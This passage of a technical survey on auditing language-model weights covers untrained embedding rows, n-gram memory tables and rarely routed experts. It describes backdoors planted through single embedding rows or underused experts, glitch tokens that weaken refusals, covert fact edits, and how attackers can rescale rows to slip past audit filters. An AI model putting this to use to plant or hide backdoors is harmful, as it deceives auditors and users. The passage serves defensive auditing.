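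Glitch tokens can still be a safety problem. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model, and an AI judge rated 23.4% of the responses unsafe. The judge rated only 6.1% unsafe with the replacement tokens, although the text of the requests was identical. Evidently, an unfamiliar vector can weaken a model's refusals. But the harmful knowledge in those answers was already in the shared weights, so the result isn't evidence that the token's row contained a skill.

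### Reserved rows that look trained

The indicators are most useful when they contradict a model's documentation. A row that the tokenizer files label reserved or unused, or one beyond the end of the vocabulary, should look untrained. If it doesn't, the auditor should investigate how it got its values.

The other reserved rows are the best comparison for such a row, because they probably started from the same distribution and went through the same decay. At a width of 4,096, a reserved input row that is 10% longer than the rest is about nine standard deviations above their average length. An auditor using cosine distance should leave the row being tested out of the reference average, because including it makes the row look closer to the others than it is.

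Land and Bartolo found clear examples of the expected pattern. In Command R, more than 1,400 emoji tokens that the tokenizer could never produce were all clearly untrained. In Jamba v0.1, 1,542 special tokens are untrained and only the start-of-text marker is trained, an exception that needs no further investigation.

Other exceptions are harder to interpret. Land and Bartolo often found that tokens they expected to be untrained, such as mask tokens, had been seen in training. The likely explanation is harmless. Code repositories and guides about language models contain the names of these tokens as ordinary text, and some tokenizers convert a typed name into the special token itself. Developers also reserve tokens so that they can fine-tune a model later without changing its tokenizer, and they may have used one for a chat or tool-use feature.

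An auditor can check these explanations. If leaked text trained the row, the token's name should appear in public code, and the tokenizer should convert the typed name into the token. If a product feature uses the token, the token should appear in the model's chat template or documentation. A single trained row among hundreds of numbered placeholders is harder to explain by leakage, because a published file listing the placeholders would tend to train them all about equally. If no explanation fits, the auditor should prioritize examining what the row holds.

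### When the signs mislead

The main practical problem is that developers seldom document how they initialised the table or applied decay. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output table instead. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply decay only to weights that a training step uses, so the rows of absent tokens don't shrink to zero, although they are still fairly short. In Rakuten 7B, which extends another model's vocabulary for Japanese, the added tokens form their own cluster, so an auditor should compare their rows with each other, not with the original ones.

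It can be unclear how a row ended up near zero. Quemy reports that the near-zero rows of GLM-4.7 share one direction. Weight decay alone would have left independent random rows pointing in unrelated directions, so something else must have shaped these rows.

Some rows look trained before their first update. When Rana and colleagues gave an existing Llama model their new tokenizer, they set each new token's row to the average of the rows for the smaller tokens that used to spell it. Liu, Yu and colleagues explain in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) that tools for combining models with different vocabularies also build new rows from weighted sums of existing ones. These rows inherit learned content, even if they haven't been trained since they were added. If the original model is available, the auditor can recompute the average. An exact match means that later training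 didn't change the row.

Merging and compression make trained and untrained parameters even harder to tell apart. If someone averages two models and only one was trained on a certain token, that token's row in the merged model mixes a trained row with an untrained one. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision, can round a very short row to exact zeros if it shares a scale with longer rows. It can also erase the small differences in length that the comparison of reserved rows depends on.

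Knowing that a token's row is untrained also reveals little about how the rest of the model responds to that token. A random vector can be distinctive enough for later layers to detect, and fine-tuning can change those layers without changing the embedding table, as in Khilar's models.

Deliberate tampering is a more serious problem. An attacker who can edit the weights can rescale a row to any length, so a short row is weak evidence that nobody trained it. The attacker can also change the row's direction, which makes the cosine test unreliable for the same reason. Liu and colleagues planted rows they had constructed, and the simple statistical filters they tried failed to catch them. When tampering is possible, the auditor should follow up reserved rows that look trained, but should also keep untrained-looking rows on the list unless they are exactly zero or match a trusted copy of their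 starting values.

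## Inspecting the rows of rare tokens and n-grams

After listing the unread rows that may have been trained, an auditor examines what they contain. The more a row could hold, the more worrying it is. A single row can hold far more than the meaning of one token, and it's much harder to read that content back from the stored numbers.

### How much text fits in one row

A row of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, or 8 KiB. Dividing by the bits needed to specify one token gives an upper limit on the length of text it could store. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that limit is

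$$L\le\frac{d\,b}{\log_2|V|}=\frac{4{,}096\times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256}\approx 3{,}862\ \text{tokens},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the row, $b$ the bits per entry and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues measured how much of this space a model can use. They froze the model, put one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted only that vector until the model could predict the text from it. The vector has the same size as an embedding row and enters the model at the same place, so the result applies directly to rows. With one vector, Llama 3.1 8B correctly predicted over 99% of the tokens in book passages of up to 1,568 tokens (more than a thousand words). The model had the true text up to each point, which makes the task slightly easier than writing out the whole passage unaided.

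The model could predict some of the tokens from its own knowledge of English. For random words, which it can't guess, the limit was 792 tokens. Compared with the model alone, the vector added about 1,094 correct tokens for books and 623 for random words, or 28% and 16% of the theoretical limit. Fan fiction published after the models' release gave almost the same results as the books, so memorisation alone doesn't explain them.

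Capacity varied a lot between models. One vector held 512 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B but only 128 in Pythia 2.8B, which is larger and older. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors held 7,168 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B. A rare phrase of several tokens could therefore hold more than a single rare token.

The experiment fitted each vector to one particular text. Ordinary training is unlikely to fill a row this way, so the figures show what somebody could store on purpose.

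### Storing text, selecting a skill and computing

A row can also act as a switch. In *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) trained one vector to make a model perform up to nine tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French. The user's message contained only a task number and an item. Accuracy did not measurably fall as the number of tasks rose to nine, even in a one-billion-parameter model. The vector replaced an internal vector at an early layer, not an embedding row, so this is less direct evidence about rows. But brief instructions for nine such tasks would take only about a hundred tokens, well within the capacity that Kuratov and colleagues measured at the input.

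The model already contained the capitals and the French words, and the vector only had to select among these skills. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar effect with even fewer numbers. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. A hundred 16-bit numbers hold 200 bytes, too little to contain a complex skill, so most of the skill must have been in the model already. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. A row of 4,096 numbers is at the low end of that range, though the comparison is loose because the parameters in the study were not all in one row.

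A row can therefore store text, or select a skill that the rest of the network already has. It can't carry out a long computation itself, because it is a fixed list of numbers that the model copies into its first layer. The layers that every input shares do all the processing. A row could contain written instructions for a procedure, but the shared layers would have to be able to follow them.

This roughly limits the effect of one row to what somebody could get from the same model with a well-chosen prompt of about a thousand tokens. The limit is rough because a trained vector need not correspond to any text, and it might influence the model in ways that no prompt does. A row could still do harm within this limit. It could hold a web address or a false claim, or it could weaken the model's refusals, as glitch tokens sometimes do.

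A simple backdoor needs very little of this capacity. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) changed the row of one rare word in text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model from Google. The classifiers then gave a chosen label to almost any text containing that word. Their predictions for all other text stayed exactly the same, as follows from the independence argument. The later TrojFM attack, described above, also worked in large language models by changing only the trigger's rows.

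### How an n-gram memory works

N-gram memories contain far more rows than token embedding tables. The design that Cheng and colleagues call Engram works as follows when the model reaches the last word of "Princess of Wales":

1. **Merging.** The software first replaces each token number with a shared one for all variants of the same text, such as "Apple" with and without a capital letter. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash this reduces 129,280 token numbers to 99,092.
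2. **Collecting n-grams.** It takes the short sequences that end at the current token, here "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also uses sequences of four tokens.
3. **Hashing.** A hash function is a fixed arithmetic rule that turns the token numbers in a sequence into a row address. Each sequence length has eight hash functions, each with its own table, so every sequence retrieves eight rows.
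4. **Combining.** The model joins all the retrieved rows into one long vector $e$ and multiplies it by two trained matrices. The results are a key, $k=W_K e$, and a value, $v=W_V e$.
5. **Gating.** The model compares the key with the token's current vector $h$, which already reflects the earlier text, to get the gate $\alpha$. It then adds $\alpha v$ to $h$.

The gate is

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)^{\top}\,\mathrm{norm}(k)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

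where $d$ is now the length of $h$, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the memory doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and the rows have little effect. Cheng and colleagues found that it opened widely at the ends of names and set phrases, including "Princess of Wales". (The original design also has a small smoothing step, and the version in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash adjusts the gate formula slightly.)

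Chen and colleagues give the dimensions of two current models, from which the last column follows:

| Model | Rows | Numbers per row | Rows read per token | Most that a million-token test can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 768,022,850 | 256 | 48 | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 320,001,536 | 160 | 16 | 5.0% |

The DeepSeek tables hold about 197 billion parameters and make up 40% of the model's files. Each token looks up 48 rows, one from each of the 24 tables in both layers. A million tokens cause 48 million lookups, so the test would reach at most 6.2% of the rows, and fewer if any row is looked up more than once.

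Real text repeats itself, so the true share is lower. Chen and colleagues counted lookups over 115 million tokens of mostly English text. In a table for two-token sequences, half of the lookups went to about 52,000 of its 16 million rows. If a test of a million tokens follows the same pattern, about 500,000 lookups in such a table go to those popular rows, and the other 500,000 reach at most 500,000 more. That is at most 552,000 rows, or 3.5% of the table. With the full million allowed for each table of longer sequences, the total is

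$$\frac{16\times 552{,}000+32\times 1{,}000{,}000}{768{,}022{,}850}\approx 5.3\%.$$

At least 727 million rows would go unread. Making the test much longer would reduce that number only slowly, because half of the rows in each two-token table were still unread after 115 million tokens.

Ordinary users will often reach these rows. On PopQA's questions about little-known people and works, 14% of the lookups in the first layer's two-token tables went to rows that the 115 million tokens had never reached. Chen and colleagues also estimated each lookup's importance by combining the gate, the row's length and a factor for the table, and these rows accounted for 23% of the total estimated importance. On Chinese text, 43% of the lookups in the two-token tables went to rows that the mostly English count had missed.

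### What n-gram rows hold

The tables mainly seem to hold facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the memory in their 27-billion-parameter model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. They also tried different ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters between experts and memory, and giving memory 20–25% worked best. Giving it much more hurt performance, which they attribute to lost capacity for reasoning that depends on context.

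In one apparent exception, Han and colleagues removed the tables from LongCat-Flash-Lite, and its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 90.8 to 13.0. The drop doesn't show that the rows can do arithmetic, because the shared layers had always received the tables' output during training, and removing it gave them inputs they hadn't been trained to handle. Cheng and colleagues warn about the same mismatch between training and testing in their own experiment.

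Changing rows provides stronger evidence than removing them. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced facts in a model by adjusting only n-gram rows. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, the new answer became more likely than the original on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rephrasings not used for editing. The score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. Somebody with access to the tables could therefore change a model's answers about an obscure person or product, and a test that never mentions the subject would probably miss the change.

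### Hash collisions

Many different sequences share each row. The 99,092 merged tokens form about 9.8 billion possible pairs, so on average about 600 pairs share each of the 16 million rows in a two-token table. In a three-token table, the average is about 61 million sequences per row. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, but enough do to complicate an audit in several ways.

Different phrases can share a row. If a test includes "of Wales", the model reads that phrase's row, which an unrelated phrase that appears in no test may also use. Row coverage therefore overstates phrase coverage. Evidence that a row was trained is ambiguous for the same reason, because a common phrase can train a row that a rare phrase also uses.

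Second, an auditor can't work backwards from a suspicious row to a single phrase. The practical approach is to collect candidate phrases from a large body of text and from lists of names, compute their addresses, and check which ones lead to suspicious rows. This requires the exact hash functions and the table of merged tokens, as well as the weights.

Having eight tables per sequence length makes the search easier. Two given sequences have about a one in 16 million chance of sharing a row in one table, and they almost never share rows in all eight. If the auditor has flagged a share $q$ of the rows in each table, an unrelated phrase has all eight of its rows flagged with probability of about $q^8$, which is one in ten million billion for $q=1\%$. A phrase whose eight rows are all flagged is very unlikely to be a coincidence. This test only works if the phrase is among the candidates and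 the change affected most of its rows.

Collisions also make it hard to change a row for one phrase alone, since the change affects every phrase that uses the row. Cai and colleagues penalise large changes to frequently used rows for this reason. A careless change to a frequently used row may therefore show up in ordinary tests, but a change to rows that only rare phrases use probably won't.

### Ranking rows by length and shift

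The simplest inspection ranks rows by length, because a row trained heavily for a special purpose may be unusually long. This ranking needs no reference model but is easy to defeat. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the altered row had exactly its original length, so the ranking would not have found it.

If the auditor has a reference model with the same vocabulary, the shift of each row is more informative:

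$$\Delta_i=\lVert e_i-e_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert .$$

Weight decay alone can shorten a row, so the auditor should also check whether the row's direction changed. If the developer supplies the fine-tuning data, the auditor can identify tokens that never appeared in it. In an untied model, the input rows of these tokens should have kept their direction apart from rounding, so any larger change needs an explanation.

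Without the data, the auditor has to allow for how common each token is. Ordinary fine-tuning updates the rows of common words most often, so these tend to top a list of raw shifts. A suitable score divides the shift by the logarithm of the token's frequency $f_i$ in general text:

$$s_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\log\max(f_i,f_0)}.$$

The floor $f_0$ keeps the divisor for very rare tokens from being near zero. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used a frequency-adjusted shift score of this kind in *Fine-mixing*. An attacker who spreads the change over many tokens, or keeps it small, could still avoid a high score.

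N-gram rows need a different correction. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, frequently read rows tend to be shorter. Chen and colleagues measured a rank correlation between length and frequency of −0.45 in the two-token tables, about −0.3 for three tokens and −0.1 for four. A long row for a rare phrase is therefore normal, and the auditor should compare each row with others of similar frequency in the same table. Rows whose n-grams never occur in the counting text must form one large group. Untrained rows in this group need not be short if the tables were trained without weight decay, as Cheng and colleagues' were.

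Rows of the same length can influence the model by different amounts. By Chen and colleagues' measure, a two-token row contributes 2.3 to 2.9 times as much squared length to the model's vector as a four-token row of the same length. The auditor can account for this by multiplying each row by its own block of the value matrix and ranking the products by length. The gate never exceeds 1, so in DeepSeek's version the length of the product is the most that the row's own value can add to a stream of the model's internal vector.

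Compression can hide small shifts. The two-level code that Chen and colleagues describe stores a DeepSeek row in about two bits per number, with an average error of about 27% of the row's length. An auditor comparing compressed tables with an uncompressed reference could miss shifts smaller than that error. Compressing the reference with the same code and settings should solve this, because unchanged rows would then produce identical codes.

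### Looking for meaning in a row

Once a ranking has identified unusual rows, an auditor can investigate what one of them means by listing its nearest neighbours, the rows with the highest cosine similarity to it. The row of a rare surname would normally be near other names. If it is near words for shell commands in the suspect model but not in the reference model, the auditor has a specific association to investigate. Comparing one row with all 128,256 rows in a table takes about half a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second.

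How much a row's nearest neighbours reveal probably depends on how the row was made. In their main experiments, Ardoin and colleagues built each vector by adding up internal vectors from a written prompt, with learned weights. The result stayed closest to the vectors of the prompt's key words, which suggests that neighbours could reveal content made this way. Kuratov and colleagues instead optimised each vector directly to reproduce a text, and they describe the nature of these vectors as largely unclear. An auditor might notice that such a row has no close neighbours, but would have no known way to read the thousand words in it without feeding the vector to a model and seeing what it generates.

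Neighbours are probably less useful in an n-gram memory. A DeepSeek row supplies only one twenty-fourth of the vector the model assembles at each layer, and the auditor should compare it only with rows from the same table. Chen and colleagues found that the rows look much like independent random vectors. Han and colleagues did find structure in a two-token table. Among the 4,096 rows the model reads most, 16 shared directions account for 19–21% of the squared length, compared with 6.25% for random vectors. But those are the rows the model is most likely to have already read during a test.

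An auditor can also project a row onto the vocabulary by multiplying it by the output table and listing the highest-scoring tokens. For an n-gram, it makes more sense to do this for the whole phrase. The auditor fetches all of the phrase's rows, computes the value $v$ from the stored matrix, and multiplies $v$ by the output table. No text has to pass through the model, because the addresses depend only on the tokens.

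The projection skips every layer between the row and the output, so its results are only hints. It is most reliable when a vector already resembles a prediction. Cheng and colleagues applied the same projection to whole internal vectors and found that the early layers of their Engram models were closer to the final prediction than those of a comparable model without memory. This suggests the method may work better for n-gram values than for token rows in untied models, whose input and output tables can use quite different directions. Nobody has shown that the projection would reveal a fact planted in the way Cai and colleagues describe.

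### Reading the output table as a whole

Another method looks for patterns across the entire output table. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into separate directions ranked by strength:

$$W=USV^{\top}.$$

Each column of $V$ is a direction that the model's final vector can take. The matching column of $U$ contains a score for each token, showing how strongly that direction favours it. The diagonal entries of $S$ are the strengths of the directions. The paper lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions. The analysis takes five lines of code and runs in minutes on one GPU.

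The lists are often easy to interpret. One direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B favours software terms such as "Dependencies" and "Errors". The most coherent one in Gemma-2-2B favours English words spelled with the long "s" used in print before the nineteenth century. Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B favour words omitted from the paper on ethical grounds. These directions appear both before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

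These lists are good evidence about the training text but weaker evidence about behaviour. What a model is most likely to say also depends on which final vectors the other layers produce. The table doesn't contain this information, but the paper still presents the lists as the model's most likely output. A model can have an offensive group of words in its vocabulary and rarely use them. The published code shows only the tokens with the highest scores, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so an auditor should check the lowest scores too.

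The method is poorly suited to finding a single altered row. If somebody changes one row by a vector $\delta$, no singular value can change by more than $\lVert\delta\rVert$. The strongest direction in Gemma-2-2B has a singular value of about 410, built up from 256,000 rows, so a modest change to one row would barely affect it. The method also examines only the output table, so in an untied model it would miss a backdoor that changes only an input row.

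### When the embedding tables were frozen

The most serious limitation of every method in this section is that developers and attackers can change a model's behaviour without changing its embedding tables. The lists for Gemma-2-2B are the same before and after instruction tuning, and the coherence of each direction differs by less than 0.003, even though the tuning changed how the model responds to requests. In Khilar's backdoored models, fine-tuning did not change the embedding table, so every row would have had a shift of zero.

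A shift of zero means that nobody has altered the row since the reference model, so an auditor who trusts the reference can take the row off the list. It provides no assurance about the layers that process the row.

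## Checking experts that the tests rarely select

In a model with experts, most of the weights that process an embedding row belong to those experts. Chen and Yao (2026) found that routed experts hold 89.6% of the parameters in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*). Each token uses only eight of the 256 routed experts in a layer. If a test rarely selects some of these experts, its scores are weak evidence about a large part of the model. An auditor therefore needs to know how common this is and what the stored weights show about the rarely selected experts.

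### What an expert can add to the output

Let $r_i$ be the router's row for expert $i$, so that the expert's score on a token with vector $h$ is $s_i=r_i\cdot h$. With a shared expert added to the formula given earlier, a layer of Qwen3.6 computes

$$y=\sum_{i\in S(h)} g_i(h)\,E_i(h)+g_{\mathrm{sh}}(h)\,E_{\mathrm{sh}}(h),\qquad g_i(h)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in S(h)}e^{s_j}},$$

where $S(h)$ is the set of the eight experts with the highest scores, $E_{\mathrm{sh}}$ is the shared expert, and $g_{\mathrm{sh}}$ is its own gate.

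An expert outside $S(h)$ has no term in the sum, so it has no direct effect on $y$. An expert in $S(h)$ adds a vector of length $g_i(h)\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$, which is at most the length of the expert's own output because the routing weights $g_i$ are positive and sum to one. In Chen and Yao's measurements, the top-scoring expert got roughly a quarter of the total weight.

This limit applies only to the direct effect. Later layers can amplify a small change to a token's vector, attention can copy the change to other tokens, and the change can affect which experts run next.

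The score of an unselected expert does not appear in the formula for $g_i$, so its router row affects only whether the expert is selected. When Chen and Yao chose the eight experts at random, perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly the model predicts it) rose by 1,667%, compared with 49.7% when they kept the router's choices but gave all eight experts equal weight.

### How much use experts get

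A dormant expert is one that no test ever selects, much like an embedding row that no test ever reads. Chen and Yao looked for such experts by logging the routing of 500,000 tokens each of Wikipedia text and Python code. With perfectly even routing, each expert would have run about 15,700 times per domain. The median number of never-selected experts per layer was zero, and no layer had more than one in either domain. In the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the median was one out of 512. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports three unused experts out of 8,192 in a different design, and Jha's log of 3.15 million tokens showed a similar result.

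Training explains much of this. Without correction, a router tends to send all tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a penalty or an adjustment that evens out the load. The rare expert that is never selected in 500,000 tokens may still run occasionally, since by the rule of three its selection rate could be as high as six per million tokens.

Use is still very uneven. In each layer, the most-used half of the experts received 88.8% of the routing weight on Wikipedia text and 81.3% on code. The most-used experts also differed between Wikipedia text and code. Out of 256 experts, the top 64 for each had an overlap of 0.164, or about 10 experts, while two random sets of 64 would share 16 on average. The difference between the two patterns of use was 2.5 times as large in the last layer as in the first.

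The half of the experts that were busiest on Wikipedia text received only 38.0% of the routing weight on code. The other half received 62% of the weight on code, but only about 11% on Wikipedia text. A test made only of encyclopedic text would use nearly every expert at least once, and so show almost full coverage, while hardly using the experts that receive most of the routing weight on code.

Jha found the same pattern by deleting the half of Qwen3.6's experts that mattered least for code. The model's score on the coding test HumanEval+ went from 89.0% to 89.6%, so that score evidently depended very little on the deleted experts, but its perplexity on general chat more than doubled.

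Experts in these models are therefore rarely unused altogether, but they often go unused in particular domains. The evidence for this is strongest in the Qwen models, which have hundreds of small experts per layer. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64. It found that experts received tokens from each part of a mixed corpus roughly in proportion to that part's share of the text. Models with fewer experts may be less able to specialize them by subject.

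Experts also usually respond to more than one subject. Lasy and colleagues split the models' internal vectors into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable pattern in the text. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. For example, one expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. A cookery test could select that expert thousands of times without showing how it handles code.

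These gaps concern routed experts, since shared experts run on every input. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) recorded which experts contributed strongly to each answer in 13 open models. In the models with shared experts, the ten most frequent contributors on MMLU were all shared.

### Why the log must cover generated text

The router is a linear map, so tokens with similar internal vectors are sent to similar sets of experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) shows that very different prompts can therefore use similar experts. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts used for the two prompts diverged once the model began to generate an answer to the question.

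Wang and colleagues then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. The model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts from four subjects, but its error on generated answers rose substantially. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities of the letters A to D directly after the prompt, without generating an answer, so on a model like gpt-oss-20b they could leave most of the experts in the final layers almost unused. Wang and colleagues did not find a comparable collapse in ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which is not a reasoning model, so an auditor can't assume that every model has it.

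A list of the test's topics is a poor substitute for a log of which experts were selected. Wang and colleagues also compared expert use on written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as many as solutions by one model to different problems. How a text is written seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it solves. The auditor should therefore ask for separate selection counts for each domain, with prompts and answers also counted separately.

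### Capabilities placed in chosen parameters

Ordinary training spreads a capability over many experts and shared layers. Three methods let a developer instead concentrate the capability in chosen parameters and later remove it.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which text. In ordinary training, the learning signal for an intermediate value $v$ is a sum over the later values $u$ that depend on it. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a mask $\alpha$ that depends on the training text $z$:

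$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{vu}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}.$$

Setting every mask to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting a connection's mask to 0 stops the signal on that connection. The whole network still runs on every text.

Cloud and colleagues first trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons, routed the learning from those stories to them, and deleted these neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject more thoroughly than retraining without the labelled stories, but it also hurt performance on the other stories. They attribute the success to absorption, in which neurons that have learned from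 labelled text also help to predict similar unlabelled text, so the rest of the network learns less from it. An alternative design gave the labelled stories their own expert and all other text a general expert. Deleting the forest expert worked only when every forest story was labelled, because otherwise the general expert learned the subject from the unlabelled ones.

They also trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology to 80 hidden units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the immediate damage was general. After briefly training the model on web text to repair the damage and retraining it on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The larger lasting increase on biology is evidence of localisation,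 although it was modest.

In selective gradient masking (December 2025), Shilov and colleagues mask the weight updates so that text on the target subject changes only the reserved parameters. They set those parameters to zero on text labelled as general, so the others learn to work without them. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units per layer for biology. With these set to zero, the model was worse at predicting biology than models trained on filtered data, at equal performance on other subjects. The method needed about 5% more computation.

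The removal was also hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost the subject. This took 350 steps, the same number as for a model whose training data had excluded biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. It took only 50 steps for a model treated with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal vectors on the target subject.

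In a separate test on a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, the unreserved parameters learned about as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as they would have from 965,000 in ordinary training. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But all of these models are tiny by current standards, and none has experts.

Jin and colleagues (October 2026) apply the idea to finished models with 26 billion parameters or more by adding new experts. These begin as copies of the existing experts that the router selects more often for hazardous text than for general text. During training, extra penalties steer hazardous tokens towards the new experts and general tokens away from them. Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

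The drop on WMDP-Bio from 80.8% to 32.4% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, described earlier, depends on that last step. Deletion alone left the model at 62.9%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The new experts were enough to restore the capability to a cleaned model, but much of that knowledge was also stored elsewhere. A control experiment on a third model, Intern-S2, showed that the choice of experts mattered. Deleting eight random original experts per layer lowered the score only from 79.4% to 78.9%, whereas deleting the eight new ones lowered it to 64.3%. General knowledge was about the same in both cases.

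Resistance to relearning depends on who fine-tunes the model. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instruction data that excluded life-science material.

| Model | Deletion and cleanup, no fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the new experts in place, then deletion | Deletion first, then fine-tuning | RMU alone, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 78.3% |
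| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 60.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the results for fine-tuning before deletion, which only the developer can do. Anyone who downloads the public model gets it with the new experts already deleted, so the higher scores for fine-tuning after deletion better indicate what they could recover. Those scores come from fine-tuning on unrelated data, so deliberate retraining on biology would probably recover more.

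Attackers can make use of neglected experts as well: *BadMoE* (2025) describes a backdoor that relies on experts underused on a task.

### What the stored weights show about an expert

An auditor without a routing log can still compare the experts in a layer with one another. Adding the same vector to every router row changes all the scores by the same amount, which affects neither the selection nor the routing weights in the formula above. The auditor should therefore subtract the average row $\bar r$ first. The gap between an expert's score and the layer's average score then has a limit:

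$$|s_i-\bar s|=|(r_i-\bar r)\cdot h|\le\lVert r_i-\bar r\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert.$$

An expert with a very short centred row always scores close to the average, so it will rarely be among the top eight of 256. Some routers also add a fixed bias to each score, and a strongly negative bias excludes an expert on almost every input. A test may have missed experts with either trait. Moderate differences in bias are normal, because some developers adjust the biases during training to balance the load across experts.

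Row length is only a rough guide, because expert selection also depends on the directions of the internal vectors. Wang and colleagues found that token vectors in gpt-oss-20b become more alike in deeper layers, and that the router learns to suppress the direction they share. They didn't find this suppression in Trinity-Mini, whose developers balanced the load in another way. If a trusted base model is available, the auditor can run it on varied text, record the vectors that enter each router, and multiply them by the suspect's router rows. The auditor can then estimate which experts the suspect would select, without running the suspect itself. If fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers, the estimate becomes less reliable with depth.

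Expert norms help to show how strongly an expert could act when selected. An expert in these models usually has three matrices:

$$E(h)=\big[(hW_u)\odot\phi(hW_g)\big]W_d,$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed function applied to each number and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Doubling $W_u$ and halving $W_d$ leaves the output unchanged, so the auditor should compare the product of their norms, not each norm alone. Gemma-4 also stores a separate scale for every expert. Chen and Yao read all 3,840 of these from the model's files and found values of 1.000 ± 0.011, so a scale of 3 would be obvious. The auditor should multiply the scale into $W_d$ before comparing norms, because either of them can amplify an expert.

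Similarity between experts can reveal copying. An expert's hidden units can be reordered without changing its output, so they have to be matched up before two experts are compared. Two nearly identical experts in a layer where the others are unrelated suggest that somebody added one as a copy, as Jin and colleagues did, although further training makes the copy drift away from its source. Some developers start all the experts in a layer from one ordinary feed-forward block, so similar experts are unremarkable in their models. Wang and colleagues think this shared starting point is why the experts of Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, specialise so little.

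The difference from a base model is the most informative of these readings. For the weights $\theta_i$ of expert $i$, the training gradient is a sum over the tokens that selected it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_i}=\sum_{t:\,i\in S(h_t)} g_i(h_t)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(h_t)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}.$$

An expert that no fine-tuning token selects gets no gradient, just like the input row of a token absent from the data. The experts that changed most should therefore be ones that the fine-tuning tokens selected often. If a developer says a model was fine-tuned on code, but the largest changes are in experts that code rarely selects, the auditor should ask why. An expert identical to its trusted counterpart contains nothing new, though a changed router row could still send it different tokens.

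### Matching router rows to tokens

The auditor may also want to know which inputs would select a particular expert. A simple approach is to multiply the expert's router row by every token's embedding row and list the tokens with the highest results. Leaving aside the rescaling that most models apply before the router, the expert's score has two parts:

$$r_i\cdot h=r_i\cdot e_x+r_i\cdot c,$$

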